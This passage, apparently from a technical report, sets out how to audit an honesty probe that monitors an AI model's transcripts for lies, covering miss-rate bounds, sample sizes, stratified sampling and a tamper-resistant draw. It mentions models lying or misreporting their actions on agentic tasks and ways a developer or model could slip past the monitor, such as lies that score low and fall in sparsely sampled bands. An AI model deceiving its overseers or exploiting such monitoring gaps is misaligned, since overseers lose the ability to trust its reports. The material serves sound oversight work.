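Even if the auditor read all 9,700,000 available transcripts and found no lies, the 200,000 unreadable transcripts could all contain lies. Since the probe caught 10,000 lies, its miss rate could be as high as 200,000 ÷ 210,000, or 95%. A larger sample of the readable traffic would not reduce that uncertainty.

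Nobody expects every unreadable transcript to be dishonest. The second row is a reasonable guess if these customers use the model in much the same way as everyone else, but customers do not choose their privacy settings at random. Banks and hospitals that refuse logging may also use more agents on long tasks, which give the model more opportunities to misreport what it did. The auditor should report the miss rate for the readable traffic, the number of unreadable transcripts and how the result changes under different assumptions.

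An automated labeller might be able to read a random sample where the customer stores it and return only the number of lies. OpenAI's automated systems already process customer content this way to detect misuse. The auditor would then need another way to measure the labeller's mistakes.

### Freezing the probe and the audit rule

The developer must fix the probe and its threshold before seeing any audit labels. Suppose the auditor reads 3,000 unflagged transcripts and finds three lies, the number expected at an elusion rate of 0.1%. The developer then adds a rule that flags any transcript containing distinctive phrases from those three lies, and reports that the sample no longer contains any unflagged lies. This is true, but the new rule may catch none of the other 9,897 lies in the unflagged pool.

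A developer can also produce a misleading result without writing a special rule, by trying many thresholds on the same labels and reporting only the best one, which may look best partly by luck. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari allow a choice among several candidates if the developer lists them in advance and the auditor divides the permitted error among them. With five thresholds and a 5% overall error probability, each upper bound could have a 1% chance of being too low.

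The plan should also fix the sample size, the definition of dishonesty and the calculation of the upper bound before the auditor draws the sample. An auditor who instead keeps reading until the elusion rate looks acceptable will tend to stop after a lucky run of honest transcripts. The plan may allow early stopping if it states the stopping rule in advance and the calculation accounts for it.

The developer can still improve the probe after the audit, but the result does not apply to the new version, which needs fresh labels. According to Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, the new version needs them even if the developer learned only whether the old one passed, because that outcome also contains information about where the lies are.

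### A draw the developer cannot steer

An outside auditor needs some assurance that the developer did not select the sample to make the probe look good. *REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a procedure for customers who pay a company to fine-tune a model and want to check that the company did the work. The company must commit to its training records before anyone knows which ones the auditor will check. With a few changes, the procedure works for transcripts.

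1. The developer makes a list with one line for every transcript in the period, flagged or not. Each line contains the date, probe version, score, final flag and a hash of the text. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and finding a different file with the same hash is practically impossible. The developer adds a secret random string, called a salt, to each text before hashing it, so that outsiders cannot identify a short transcript by guessing its contents.
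2. The developer hashes the lines, then repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs until only one remains. This final hash is the root. For 10,000,000 lines, the pairing takes 24 rounds. Changing any line afterwards would change the root.
3. The developer gives the auditor the list, without the texts, along with the root. The auditor checks that they match, confirms receipt and publishes the root together with the sample size and the selection rule.
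4. Both sides wait for the next value from a public source of random numbers. Xia and colleagues specify the first value that drand, a public randomness service, releases after the company has sealed its records. Hashing this value together with the root produces the seed for the draw.
5. For each unflagged line, the auditor hashes the seed together with the line number. For a sample of 3,000, the auditor selects the 3,000 lines with the lowest results. Anyone with the list can repeat this calculation.
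6. The developer provides the text and salt for each selected line. The auditor hashes them and checks that the result matches the list.
7. The auditor records every selected transcript that the developer fails to provide and accepts no substitutes.

OpenAI does not release or share the private conversations behind its published misbehaviour rates, so an outside auditor would probably have to do step 6 on the developer's own systems.

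Step 7 can greatly change the result. Suppose the auditor finds three lies in a sample of 3,000, but the developer withholds 60 of the transcripts. The elusion rate is 3 ÷ 2,940, or 0.1%, if those 60 are left out, but 63 ÷ 3,000, or 2.1%, if they are counted as dishonest, which implies about 208,000 missed lies. An upper bound that does not depend on trusting the developer has to use the second figure. The developer can reduce suspicion by marking in the list, before the draw, which transcripts have privacy restrictions. The auditor can then distinguish these from transcripts that became unavailable only after being selected.

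The procedure also fails if the developer can try again. Xia and colleagues warn that the developer must not be able to choose among several sealed lists or several random values. At an elusion rate of 0.1%, a sample of 3,000 has about a 5% chance of containing no lies, so a developer that could privately read each sample, withdraw the list and start over would need about 20 attempts on average to get a clean one. The auditor therefore publishes the first root and uses the first random value after it.

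Xia and colleagues tested the procedure only on fine-tuning records. In their main test, the auditor checked randomly selected steps of a 100-step training run and rejected one for which the company had reported a false measurement. That test used random numbers generated locally after the company had sealed its records. A 20-step test used drand, and the draw happened to include the step the company had faked.

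None of this proves that the list was complete or accurate when the developer sealed it. The developer could delete known lies before sealing it, or mark them as flagged. Sealing a new list every day would give the developer less time to find and alter them. The auditor can also check the number of lines against billing records, and the flags against those that staff received at the time.

The auditor can also use the model as an ordinary customer and later look for those conversations in the list. If the developer had removed 1% of all transcripts at random, an auditor with 300 such conversations would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If the developer had removed only transcripts containing lies, the auditor would probably find none missing, unless the model had also lied to the auditor.

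## How many unflagged transcripts to read

The sample size for an audit depends mainly on how many unflagged transcripts there are for each lie the probe caught, and on the miss rate the auditor wants to rule out. In the invented month, reading 3,000 unflagged transcripts without finding a lie lets the auditor conclude, with a 5% risk of error, that the probe missed at most half of all lies. To conclude that it missed at most 5% of them, the auditor would have to read about 56,400 without finding a lie. These figures assume a simple random sample, in which every unflagged transcript is equally likely to be chosen, and a labeller who makes no mistakes. Labelling mistakes require a separate correction.

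### When the sample contains no lies

Let p be the elusion rate. A randomly drawn unflagged transcript is honest with probability 1 − p, so a sample of n transcripts contains no lies with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is 0.1%, a sample of 3,000 has about a 5% chance of containing no lies, and if p is higher, the chance is smaller still. An auditor who finds no lies can therefore rule out every elusion rate that would have made this result less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the upper bound:

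upper bound on p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so for large samples the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 3,000 transcripts, the exact bound is 0.0998% and the rule of three gives 0.1%. Multiplying the exact bound by the 9,900,000 transcripts in the unflagged pool gives at most 9,881 missed lies. Since the probe caught 10,000, its miss rate is at most 9,881 ÷ 19,881, or 49.7%.

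The 5% means that, whatever the true number of missed lies, the bound falls below it at most 5% of the time. For example, if the probe had missed 15,000 lies, a sample of 3,000 would contain none of them about 1% of the time, and the auditor would then wrongly report a bound of 9,881. The 5% does not mean there is a 95% probability that the probe missed fewer than 9,881 lies this month. To calculate that probability, the auditor would also have to assume how likely each possible number of missed lies was before the audit.

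An auditor can reverse the calculation to plan the sample. Let N₀ be the size of the unflagged pool, D the number of lies the probe caught and t the highest acceptable miss rate. The missed count can then be at most D × t ÷ (1 − t), and the rule of three gives:

n ≈ 3 × (N₀ ÷ D) × (1 − t) ÷ t

In the invented month, there are 990 unflagged transcripts for every caught lie.

| Miss rate to establish | Largest missed count allowed | Transcripts to read, if none is dishonest |
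|---|---|---|
| At most 50% | 10,000 | about 3,000 |
| At most 20% | 2,500 | about 11,900 |
| At most 10% | 1,111 | about 26,700 |
| At most 5% | 526 | about 56,400 |

If a labeller needed ten minutes per transcript, the smallest of these samples would take 500 hours and the largest 9,400.

A busier service does not necessarily need a larger sample. With ten times as much traffic and ten times as many caught lies, the ratio stays at 990 and the sample sizes do not change. But if the probe had caught only 1,000 lies in the original traffic, the auditor would have to read about ten times as many transcripts to establish the same miss rate. Measuring a probe's miss rate on a very honest model therefore requires reading many transcripts. For such a model, the auditor may prefer to set an upper bound on the number of missed lies, because ruling out more than 10,000 takes a sample of about 3,000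 however many the probe caught.

### When the sample contains one or more lies

If the auditor finds k lies, the upper bound is the largest elusion rate at which a sample of n would still have at least a 5% chance of containing k or fewer. This is the Clopper–Pearson bound. For one lie, it is the value of p that solves:

(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05

The first term is the probability of finding no lies, and the second is the probability of finding exactly one. With n = 3,000, the solution is 0.158%, where the two terms are 0.9% and 4.1%. Each additional lie found adds one term to the equation, which standard statistical software can solve. The next table shows the results for a sample of 3,000 in the invented month.

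| Lies found | Estimated missed count | Upper bound on elusion rate | Upper bound on missed count | Upper bound on miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.100% | about 9,900 | 50% |
| 1 | 3,300 | 0.158% | about 15,600 | 61% |
| 2 | 6,600 | 0.210% | about 20,800 | 67% |
| 3 | 9,900 | 0.258% | about 25,600 | 72% |

Finding one lie in the sample raises the upper bound on the miss rate from 50% to 61%, and finding three raises it to 72%. Each sampled lie represents 3,300 in the unflagged pool, so drawing one or two more by chance changes the result substantially.

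The same method gives a lower bound. If the auditor finds three lies, the smallest elusion rate that gives at least a 5% chance of finding three or more is about 0.027%, which corresponds to 2,700 missed lies. The miss rate is then between 21% and 72%, with a 5% risk of error at each end, so reporting only the 50% estimate would overstate the precision.

Ruling out a high miss rate takes far fewer labels than measuring the miss rate precisely. The relative error of an estimate depends on how many lies the auditor finds. The auditor needs to find about 384 lies to estimate the number missed to within about 10%. At an elusion rate of 0.1%, that means reading about 384,000 unflagged transcripts.

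### When the sample is a large part of the pool

The binomial formulas above treat each draw as independent, as if the auditor put every transcript back before drawing the next. In practice the auditor never draws the same transcript twice, and for this kind of sample the hypergeometric distribution is exact. If the pool contains M lies, the probability that a sample of n contains none is:

C(N₀ − M, n) ÷ C(N₀, n)

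Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The upper bound is the largest whole number M for which this probability is at least 5%. If the sample contains k lies, the auditor uses the probability of finding k or fewer instead.

In the invented month, a sample of 3,000 transcripts without lies gives a bound of 9,879 with the hypergeometric formula and 9,881 with the binomial one, a negligible difference. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari find a similarly small difference for a sample of 300 from a pool of 70,000. With a 2.5% risk of error, their bounds are 853 and about 855.

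The choice between the hypergeometric and binomial bounds matters more in a small pool, such as the traffic of a product with few users. If the auditor reads 5,000 of 10,000 transcripts and finds no lies, the hypergeometric bound is four missed lies and the binomial bound is about six. If the auditor reads all 10,000 and finds none, the hypergeometric bound is correctly zero, but the binomial bound is still three. The binomial bound is therefore safe when the sample contains no lies, but an auditor who relies on it may read more transcripts than necessary.

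### Allowing for a few lies in the sample

The sample sizes in the first table are large enough only if the auditor finds no lies, and the auditor may find some even when the probe is good. Suppose the true miss rate is 5% and the auditor reads 26,700 transcripts to show that it is at most 10%. The pool contains 526 lies, so the auditor would expect to find about 1.4 and has only a 24% chance of finding none. The auditor is more likely than not to find none only if the true miss rate is below about 2.5%.

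Dimm, in *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing*, found the same problem in legal document review. He examined a test that accepts a search only if a sample of the rejected documents contains no relevant ones. If the sample is large enough to rule out a recall below 70%, the test will usually reject the search unless its true recall is above 94%. The result can also depend on a single borderline document, and the lawyers cannot keep repeating the test until the search passes.

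An auditor can solve this by reading more transcripts and allowing a few lies among them, as long as they choose both numbers before drawing the sample. The next table shows four plans for showing that the miss rate in the invented month is at most 10%. Each has a 5% risk of passing a probe whose true miss rate is just above 10%.

| Lies allowed | Transcripts to read | Chance of passing if true miss rate is 2% | Chance of passing if true miss rate is 5% |
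|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 26,700 | 58% | 24% |
| 1 | about 42,300 | 78% | 34% |
| 3 | about 69,100 | 94% | 50% |
| 10 | about 151,200 | over 99% | 81% |

A developer who expects a miss rate of about 2% might reasonably choose the third plan. If the expected miss rate is 5%, even reading 151,200 transcripts leaves about a one-in-five chance of failing, so aiming for "at most 20%" may make more sense.

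ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR*, a practitioner's guide to technology-assisted review (software that helps lawyers find relevant documents), plans samples in a similar way. In its example, lawyers have found 4,000 relevant documents, rejected another 100,000 unread, and want to show a recall of at least 75%. To meet that target, they can have missed at most 1,333 relevant documents among those rejected, an elusion rate of 1.33%. The guide assumes that the true rate is about half that and calls for a sample of 1,078 rejected documents, allowing up to seven to be relevant.

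Dimm's own solution is to decide in stages. The lawyers sample from all documents, including those the search found, until they have 25 relevant ones. In his example, with recalls of 70% and 80% as the limits, they accept the search if it found at least 24 of the 25 and reject it if it found 14 or fewer. Otherwise they keep sampling until they have 50, then 100, 200 and finally 400 relevant documents, with new cutoffs at each stage. He chose the cutoffs so that the whole procedure has at most a 2.5% chance of accepting a search with a recall below 70%.

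This can save a lot of reading when nobody has labelled the search results, but it would be inefficient in the invented month. If the probe's true recall were 90%, a version of Dimm's procedure with a 5% risk of error would need about 39 lies on average, which means reading about 35,000 transcripts. An auditor who uses the 10,000 caught lies could read 18,000 unflagged transcripts, allow up to three lies among them, and have an 85% chance of passing. Passing would also establish a recall of at least 70%.

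Sometimes the developer wants the audit to help choose the threshold. If the auditor calculates separate bounds for ten thresholds and divides the 5% risk equally among them, each bound needs about 77% more labels. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari describe a way to avoid these extra labels when the developer has fixed the thresholds and the largest acceptable missed count in advance. The auditor tests the lowest threshold first, because it flags the most transcripts and misses the fewest lies, then moves up until one fails, and selects the last one that passed. The auditor can select a threshold that misses too many lies only if the first such threshold passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time. Each test can therefore use the full 5%. But this procedure only shows whether the selected threshold meets the limit, and doesn't provide a valid set of bounds for all ten.

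### When staff have read only some of the flags

The example so far assumes that staff have read all 100,000 flagged transcripts and know that 10,000 are dishonest. If they have read only a random sample, the number of lies the probe caught is uncertain too. For a given number of missed lies, the miss rate is higher if the probe caught fewer, so to put an upper bound on the miss rate, the auditor needs a lower bound on the number caught as well as an upper bound on the number missed.

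Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari combine the two as follows. The auditor draws separate random samples from the flagged transcripts and the unflagged pool, and divides the permitted risk of error between them. Let D_low be the lower bound on the number of caught lies, with a risk of δ₁, and M_up the upper bound on the missed count, with a risk of δ₀. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ₀ − δ₁:

miss rate ≤ M_up ÷ (D_low + M_up)

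The risks add up because the result can be wrong only if at least one of the bounds is wrong.

Suppose staff read 1,000 of the 100,000 flagged transcripts and find 100 lies, while the auditor reads 3,000 unflagged transcripts and finds none. With the 5% risk split equally, each bound has a 2.5% chance of being wrong. The Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the dishonest share of the flagged transcripts is 8.2%, or about 8,200 caught lies. The upper bound on the elusion rate is 1 − 0.025^(1/3,000), or 0.123%, which gives about 12,200 missed lies. The miss rate is therefore at most 12,200 ÷ 20,400, or 60%, compared with 50% when the caught count is known.

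An unequal split works better here because the unflagged sample contributes most of the uncertainty, but auditors must set the split before anyone sees the labels.

| Risk for unflagged sample | Risk for flagged sample | Missed lies, at most | Caught lies, at least | Miss rate, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 2.5% | about 12,200 | about 8,200 | 60% |
| 4% | 1% | about 10,600 | about 7,900 | 57% |
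| 5% | None, all flags read | about 9,900 | 10,000 | 50% |

A worked example by Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari gets a much tighter bound on the miss rate from far fewer labels. A search selects 30,000 of 100,000 sentences, and reviewers find 100 relevant ones in a sample of 500 selected sentences and none in a sample of 300 rejected ones. With an equal split, recall is at least 85%, so the miss rate is at most 15%. The rejected pool is only 2.3 times the size of the selected one, and a fifth of the selected sentences are relevant. In the invented month, the unflagged pool is 99 times the size of the flagged one, and only a tenth of the flags are correct. A small uncertainty about the elusion rate therefore has a much larger effect on the miss rate in that month than in the worked example.

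### Why a cleverer audit cannot avoid most of the reading

An auditor can choose each transcript based on earlier ones, or use the probe scores to decide where to look. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that these methods can reduce the number of labels needed only to a limited extent if the guarantee has to hold no matter which transcripts contain lies.

They consider any audit that tries to show that a pool of N₀ items contains fewer than m missed ones. The audit may adapt as it goes, use random choices and label every flagged item at no cost. It has to satisfy two conditions:

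1. If the pool contains m or more missed items, the audit wrongly reports fewer than m with a probability of at most δ.
2. If the pool contains none, the audit succeeds in reporting fewer than m with a probability of at least 1 − β.

The second condition excludes audits that avoid mistakes by never reaching a conclusion. Any audit that meets both conditions must, in a month without missed items, label on average at least this many items from the unflagged pool:

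(1 − β − δ) × N₀ ÷ m

The proof compares two months. In the first, the pool contains no lies, and the auditor reads T of its transcripts and reports that it contains fewer than m lies. The second is identical except that m randomly chosen transcripts are lies. Each transcript the auditor reads has a probability of m ÷ N₀ of being a lie, so the chance of finding at least one is at most T × m ÷ N₀. If the auditor finds none, they see exactly what they saw in the first month, so they make the same choices and report the same result, which is now wrong.

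The audit succeeds in the first month with probability at least 1 − β, so in the second month it gives the wrong answer with probability at least 1 − β − (T × m ÷ N₀), where T is now the average number of transcripts read. The first condition requires the probability of a wrong answer to be at most δ, and rearranging gives the formula.

To establish a miss rate of at most 10% in the invented month, the auditor has to rule out 1,112 or more missed lies. With β and δ both at 5%, the formula gives a minimum of about 8,000 labels. A simple random sample needs about 26,600. A better design might need a number somewhere between these two, but 1,000 labels are too few for any design. The minimum is inversely proportional to m, so halving the number of lies the auditor is willing to overlook doubles it. To be 95% sure that the pool contains no lies, an auditor using a simple random sample would have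 to read 95% of it, or about 9.4 million transcripts.

Probe scores do not change this minimum, because the guarantee must hold even if all the lies have low scores. Sampling transcripts in some score ranges more heavily can still make an estimate more precise when the missed lies are concentrated there. An auditor who wants to read fewer transcripts than the minimum has to assume something about where the lies are, and the result is then only as reliable as that assumption.

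### The elusion test in legal document review

Lawyers already use this kind of audit, which they call an elusion test. In a lawsuit, the party that has to hand over documents reads a random sample of those it rejected. According to Sidley's summary of *Deal Genius*, the court official described this as standard quality assurance, which can help show that the party's search was reasonable. Samples usually contain 1,000 to 2,400 documents, based on a 95% confidence level and a 2% margin of error.

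The upper end of that range comes from a formula for opinion polls. If s is the share of people who give a certain answer and n is the sample size, the margin of error at 95% confidence is approximately 1.96 × √(s × (1 − s) ÷ n). The margin is largest when s is 50%. At that share, a margin of 2 percentage points requires a sample of about 2,401. Grossman and Cormack (2020) note in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* that common calculators return 2,395, 2,399 or 2,405.

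They use a survey of Canadians to show why this margin is misleading for rare things. If 2% of the country's 38 million people believe the Earth is flat, that is 760,000 people, and a margin of 2 percentage points is also 760,000 people. Estimating the number of believers to within 2% with the same formula would take a sample of 518,000. In practice, the error for a rare belief is smaller than 2 percentage points, but the surveyor can calculate it only after seeing the answers. If 48 of 2,400 people hold the belief, for example, the exact interval runs from 1.48% to 2.65%.

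Rarer events are harder to estimate from a sample. If the surveyor asks 2,400 Canadians whether they received a cancer diagnosis that day, probably nobody will say yes. The exact interval then runs from zero to 0.15% of the population, or 57,000 people, although the actual number is about 617. Grossman and Cormack conclude that sampling cannot give a reasonable estimate of very small percentages.

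Missed lies are similarly rare in the invented month. The next table shows what an elusion test of the usual size could establish.

| Sample | Upper bound on missed count, if no lies found | Upper bound on miss rate | Chance of finding no lies if the probe misses half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 29,600 | 75% | 36% |
| 1,600 | about 18,500 | 65% | 20% |
| 2,400 | about 12,400 | 55% | 9% |

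If a probe misses half of all lies, the smallest sample would still have a better than one-in-three chance of coming back clean. Even if the largest sample came back clean, the probe could still have missed more than half of them.

Finding two or three items leaves the estimate similarly uncertain. The two relevant documents in the *Deal Genius* sample implied about 530 in the rejected pool, with a 90% confidence interval of about 100 to about 1,730.

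The usual sample can be adequate when the search has found many relevant documents. In another example from ACEDS, lawyers find five relevant documents in a sample of 383 from a rejected pool of 100,000, so they have probably missed between 400 and 3,000. Recall is then between 91% and 99% if the original search found 30,000 relevant documents, but between 57% and 91% if it found only 4,000.

Grossman and Cormack still recommend a total of 2,400 documents for many lawsuits, but divide them differently. Reviewers read 400 of the documents selected for production, 400 that human reviewers rejected and 1,600 that the software excluded. The third group gets the most because relevant documents are rarest there. If none of the 1,600 is relevant, the elusion rate for everything the software excluded is at most 0.23% at their confidence level. They describe this limit as coarse, but the sample can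 reveal a search that has gone badly wrong. A sample of this size could do the same for an honesty probe. If the probe had missed 100,000 lies in the invented month, 1,600 transcripts would almost certainly include several.

### Why the normal approximation fails

Many calculators use the polling formula for the final result as well as for the sample size. They add and subtract a margin of error from the observed share, which assumes that estimates from repeated samples would follow a normal distribution. This assumption is badly wrong when the auditor finds very few lies. With none in 3,000, the margin is zero, which implies that the probe missed nothing. With three, the 95% interval for the elusion rate starts below zero, which is impossible, and the formula's one-sided upper bound would be about 19,300 missed lies, well below the exact bound of 25,600.

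*Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) studies how this approximation affects recall. In its main example, a search returns 1,000 relevant documents out of 2,000 and leaves behind 3,000 relevant documents out of 100,000, so the true recall is 25%. Reviewers sample 100 documents from each group.

Each relevant document in the sample of rejected ones represents 1,000 in the pool. If half of the returned sample is relevant, the estimated recall is 100% when reviewers find no relevant documents in the rejected sample, 50% when they find one, 33% for two and 25% for three. The possible estimates cluster around these values, with wide gaps at the high end, and do not resemble a bell curve. They are also too high on average, because finding one document too few raises the estimate by more than finding one too many lowers it. Webber calculates a mean estimate of 31%.

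Webber compared nine ways to calculate a two-sided interval for recall. He judged them mainly by coverage, which is how often the interval contains the true recall. A 95% interval should contain it 95% of the time.

| Method | How it works | Webber's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Simple binomial | Treats recall as a plain percentage of the relevant documents in the sample | Very inaccurate in most conditions |
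| Normal approximation | Uses a bell curve around the estimated recall | Unstable, and biased when relevant documents are very rare or samples are large relative to the pool |
| Normal with adjusted counts (two versions) | Adds one or two to each count first | Little or no better |
| Ratio of two binomials | Uses the ratio of missed to found documents | Accurate, except that intervals are too wide when samples are large relative to the pool |
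| Beta | Calculates a probability distribution for each group's share of relevant documents | Accurate, except that intervals are too narrow when samples are large relative to the pool |
| Beta-binomial (three versions) | Does the same for the number of relevant documents in a finite pool | Best version accurate in all conditions tested |

He recommends the best beta-binomial version, a Bayesian method that starts with an assumption about how likely each possible number of relevant documents is and updates it using the sample. The starting assumption is deliberately weak, equivalent to having already seen half a relevant and half an irrelevant document in each group. The method then draws 40,000 pairs of possible numbers of relevant documents, one for the returned documents and one for the rejected ones, and calculates the recall for each pair. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

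This method is designed to give the right coverage on average, while the exact bounds in this section guarantee it for every possible missed count. The difference is large when the auditor finds no lies. For a sample of 3,000 in the invented month, the same Bayesian starting assumption gives an upper bound of about 6,300 missed lies, or a miss rate of 39%, compared with 50% for the exact method. But if the true missed count were 8,000, the sample would contain no lies about 9% of the time, and the Bayesian bound would then be too low, so its risk of error would be about 9% instead of the stated 5%.

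The exact method errs in the other direction, giving intervals that are wider than necessary. In Webber's illustration with samples of 20, 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals for a simple percentage contained the true value 97.7% of the time on average. The normal approximation averaged 85.1%, and its coverage fell almost to zero for percentages near 0% or 100%. Webber wanted accurate average coverage and left one-sided bounds with guaranteed coverage to future work. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari provide such bounds for recall. An auditor who wants to assure others that a probe misses no more than a stated share of lies should use the exact bound, because the true missed count may be one for which the Bayesian bound fails too often. Webber's method is a good choice for internal monitoring, where the developer mainly wants a realistic range.

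Webber also points out that reporting only the estimated recall rewards small samples, since a smaller sample is less likely to contain a missed document. An auditor who reads 100 transcripts in the invented month will probably find no lies and could report an estimated miss rate of 0%. But if the auditor finds none, the exact upper bound is about 292,000 missed lies, or a miss rate of 97%.

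## Using probe scores and other signals to decide where to sample

An auditor who draws a simple random sample reads mostly transcripts that the probe scored far below its threshold. If the probe works at all, missed lies should be more common just below the threshold, so the auditor may want to read more transcripts there. This does not bias the estimate as long as every unflagged transcript has a known, nonzero chance of selection and the calculation accounts for those chances. Sampling this way can make the estimate of the missed count much more precise, but it improves the upper bound less and can even make it worse.

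### Dividing the pool into score bands

Suppose the auditor divides the invented month's unflagged pool into three strata by probe score. The dishonest shares in the next table are also invented, and the auditor does not know them.

| Score band | Transcripts | Dishonest share | Missed lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top, just below the threshold | 99,000 | 1% | 990 |
| Middle | 891,000 | 0.05% | about 446 |
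| Bottom | 8,910,000 | 0.002% | about 178 |
| Whole pool | 9,900,000 | 0.016% | about 1,614 |

The auditor draws a separate random sample from each band. If band j contains N_j transcripts and the auditor reads n_j of them and finds k_j lies, the estimate is:

missed count = sum over bands of N_j × k_j ÷ n_j

Each lie found in a band therefore represents N_j ÷ n_j lies. The formula uses the scores only to divide the pool into bands, so it is unbiased even if the scores are inaccurate.

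The standard error measures how far the estimate typically falls from the true count over repeated samples. It is the square root of the variance, which depends on the true dishonest share p_j in each band:

variance = sum over bands of N_j² × p_j × (1 − p_j) ÷ n_j

(This omits a small correction that applies when reading a large part of a band.) Proportional allocation gives each band labels in proportion to its size. Neyman allocation minimizes the variance for a fixed number of labels by making n_j proportional to N_j × √(p_j × (1 − p_j)), which is nearly N_j × √p_j when lies are rare.

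The next table compares four ways to allocate 10,000 labels. The last column shows how many lies the bottom band could still contain if the auditor found none there.

| Allocation | Labels in top, middle and bottom bands | Lies found on average | Standard error of missed count | Upper bound for bottom band if none found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 100; 900; 9,000 | 1.6 | about 1,260 | about 3,000 |
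| Equal | 3,333 each | 35 | about 790 | about 8,000 |
| By expected number of lies | 6,135; 2,761; 1,104 | 63 | about 1,260 | about 24,100 |
| Neyman | 1,415; 2,861; 5,724 | 16 | about 700 | about 4,700 |

Proportional allocation is hardly better than a simple random sample, since both have standard errors of about 1,260. A simple random sample would need about 33,000 labels to match the Neyman result.

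Neyman allocation puts 57% of the labels in the bottom band, even though only 11% of the missed lies are there. The band is so large that a single lie found in it changes the estimate by more than 1,500 missed lies. Allocating by the expected number of lies finds four times as many lies as Neyman allocation, but its standard error is no better than that of a simple random sample. The additional lies make the count for the top band more precise, but this method puts too few labels in the bottom band. The number of lies found is therefore a poor way to judge a design.

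Equal allocation does well here because the dishonest shares differ by a factor of 500. It did badly in a simulation in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026). The simulation estimated how often OpenAI's GPT-5.5 correctly answered questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, where its true accuracy was 80.54%. The researchers grouped the answers by the model's reported confidence and drew labels 5,000 times under each allocation.

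With 200 labels, the typical error was 4.56 percentage points under equal allocation, 2.46 under proportional allocation and 2.41 under a Neyman allocation that used the true accuracies. A simple random sample would have had an error of about 2.8 points. Most answers fell into a few large strata, so equal allocation put too many labels in the small ones. The reported confidence was poorly calibrated for many of the models tested, but it still separated answers with different accuracies well enough to be useful.

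### Giving each transcript its own chance

Bands treat two transcripts with almost the same score very differently if a boundary falls between them. The auditor can avoid this by letting the chance of selection rise smoothly with the score, then weighting each lie found by the inverse of its chance. If π_i is the chance that transcript i enters the sample, the estimate is:

missed count = sum over the lies found of 1 ÷ π_i

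A lie with a 1-in-70 chance of being sampled appears in one audit out of 70 on average and then counts as 70 lies, so on average it counts once. Under the Neyman allocation above, a transcript's chance of being sampled is about 1 in 70 in the top band and 1 in 1,557 in the bottom band.

*Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) describes how YouTube uses this method to estimate the share of videos that break its rules. A video's chance of selection should be proportional to the square root of the share of violating videos at its score. Together with a correction for the number of videos drawn at each score, the method more than tripled the number of violating videos in YouTube's sample and narrowed the confidence interval by over 30%. In the invented month, lies are 500 times as common in the top band as in the bottom one, so a transcript in the top band should have about 22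 times the chance of selection.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that Pinterest runs every day. The system estimates the share of views that go to violating content, so an item's chance of being sampled rises with both its number of views and its risk score. A small constant added to the score ensures that items with very low scores can still be sampled. In three policy areas, using the score raised the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. Pinterest also checks that the new and old versions of the scoring model give the same estimate within sampling error, since a better score should narrow the interval without changing the estimate.

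A probe score is usually not a probability. Developers often train classifiers on sets with a far higher proportion of positive examples than real traffic, so a score of 0.3 does not mean that 30% of such transcripts are dishonest. The auditor can estimate the dishonest share at each score from earlier audits, but Liu warns that if those audits found no violations at low scores, the estimated share there will be zero and the next audit will not sample those scores at all.

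One remedy is to draw part of the sample uniformly. If a fifth of the draws are uniform, no transcript can have more than five times the weight it would have in a simple random sample of the same size. In the invented month, this would reduce the standard error under allocation by expected lies from about 1,260 to 880.

Choi and colleagues also test a two-stage design, which uses a pilot sample of ten from each stratum to decide how to allocate the remaining labels. They add half a correct and half an incorrect answer to each pilot so that no stratum appears to have zero variance. A pilot this small would not help with rare lies. In the invented month, it would usually find no lies in any of the three bands, so the auditor would estimate the same 4.5% share for each and divide the remaining labels roughly in proportion to band size. A pilot large enough to measure the share in the bottom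 band would need more labels than the whole audit.

Unfinished labelling can also bias the result if staff start with the highest scores. To correct for this, the auditor should divide the lies found in each band by the number of transcripts labelled so far, instead of the number planned. This works only if the transcripts still awaiting labels in a band are no more likely to be dishonest than the labelled ones, so Liu recommends waiting until few labels are missing.

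### When the bottom band contains no finds

Under Neyman allocation, the auditor has an 89% chance of finding no lies in the bottom band. A typical result is 14 lies in the top band, one in the middle and none in the bottom. This gives an estimate of about 1,290 missed lies, reasonably close to the true 1,614. But the standard error calculated from these results is about 410 instead of 700, because a band where no lies were found adds nothing to the calculated variance. Liu found the same problem in a simulation with 1,000 labels, where the calculated standard error was on average 40% too small when the low-risk group contained no positives.

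The exact bound from the previous section does not have this problem. With no lies in 5,724 labels, the bottom band could still contain about 4,700 lies, almost three times the number the probe missed in the whole month. Under proportional allocation, the bound for the same band would have been about 3,000. Neyman allocation makes the estimate more precise partly by taking labels from the band that limits the guarantee. The minimum number of labels from the previous section still applies.

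The danger is real, because one of the probes Kumar tested usually scored a new type of lie below honest answers. Suppose the model also tells 1,000 lies of such a type, and all of them fall in the bottom band. The probe then misses about 2,614 lies in total, but the auditor still has a 47% chance of finding none of the lies in that band. When that happens, the estimate averages only about 1,440.

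An auditor who samples only near the threshold cannot find such lies. If all 10,000 labels went to the top band, the auditor would find about 100 lies and estimate that the band contains 990, with a standard error below 100. This estimate would look precise, but it would be the same whether the bottom band contained 178 lies or 100,000.

### When the signal carries no information

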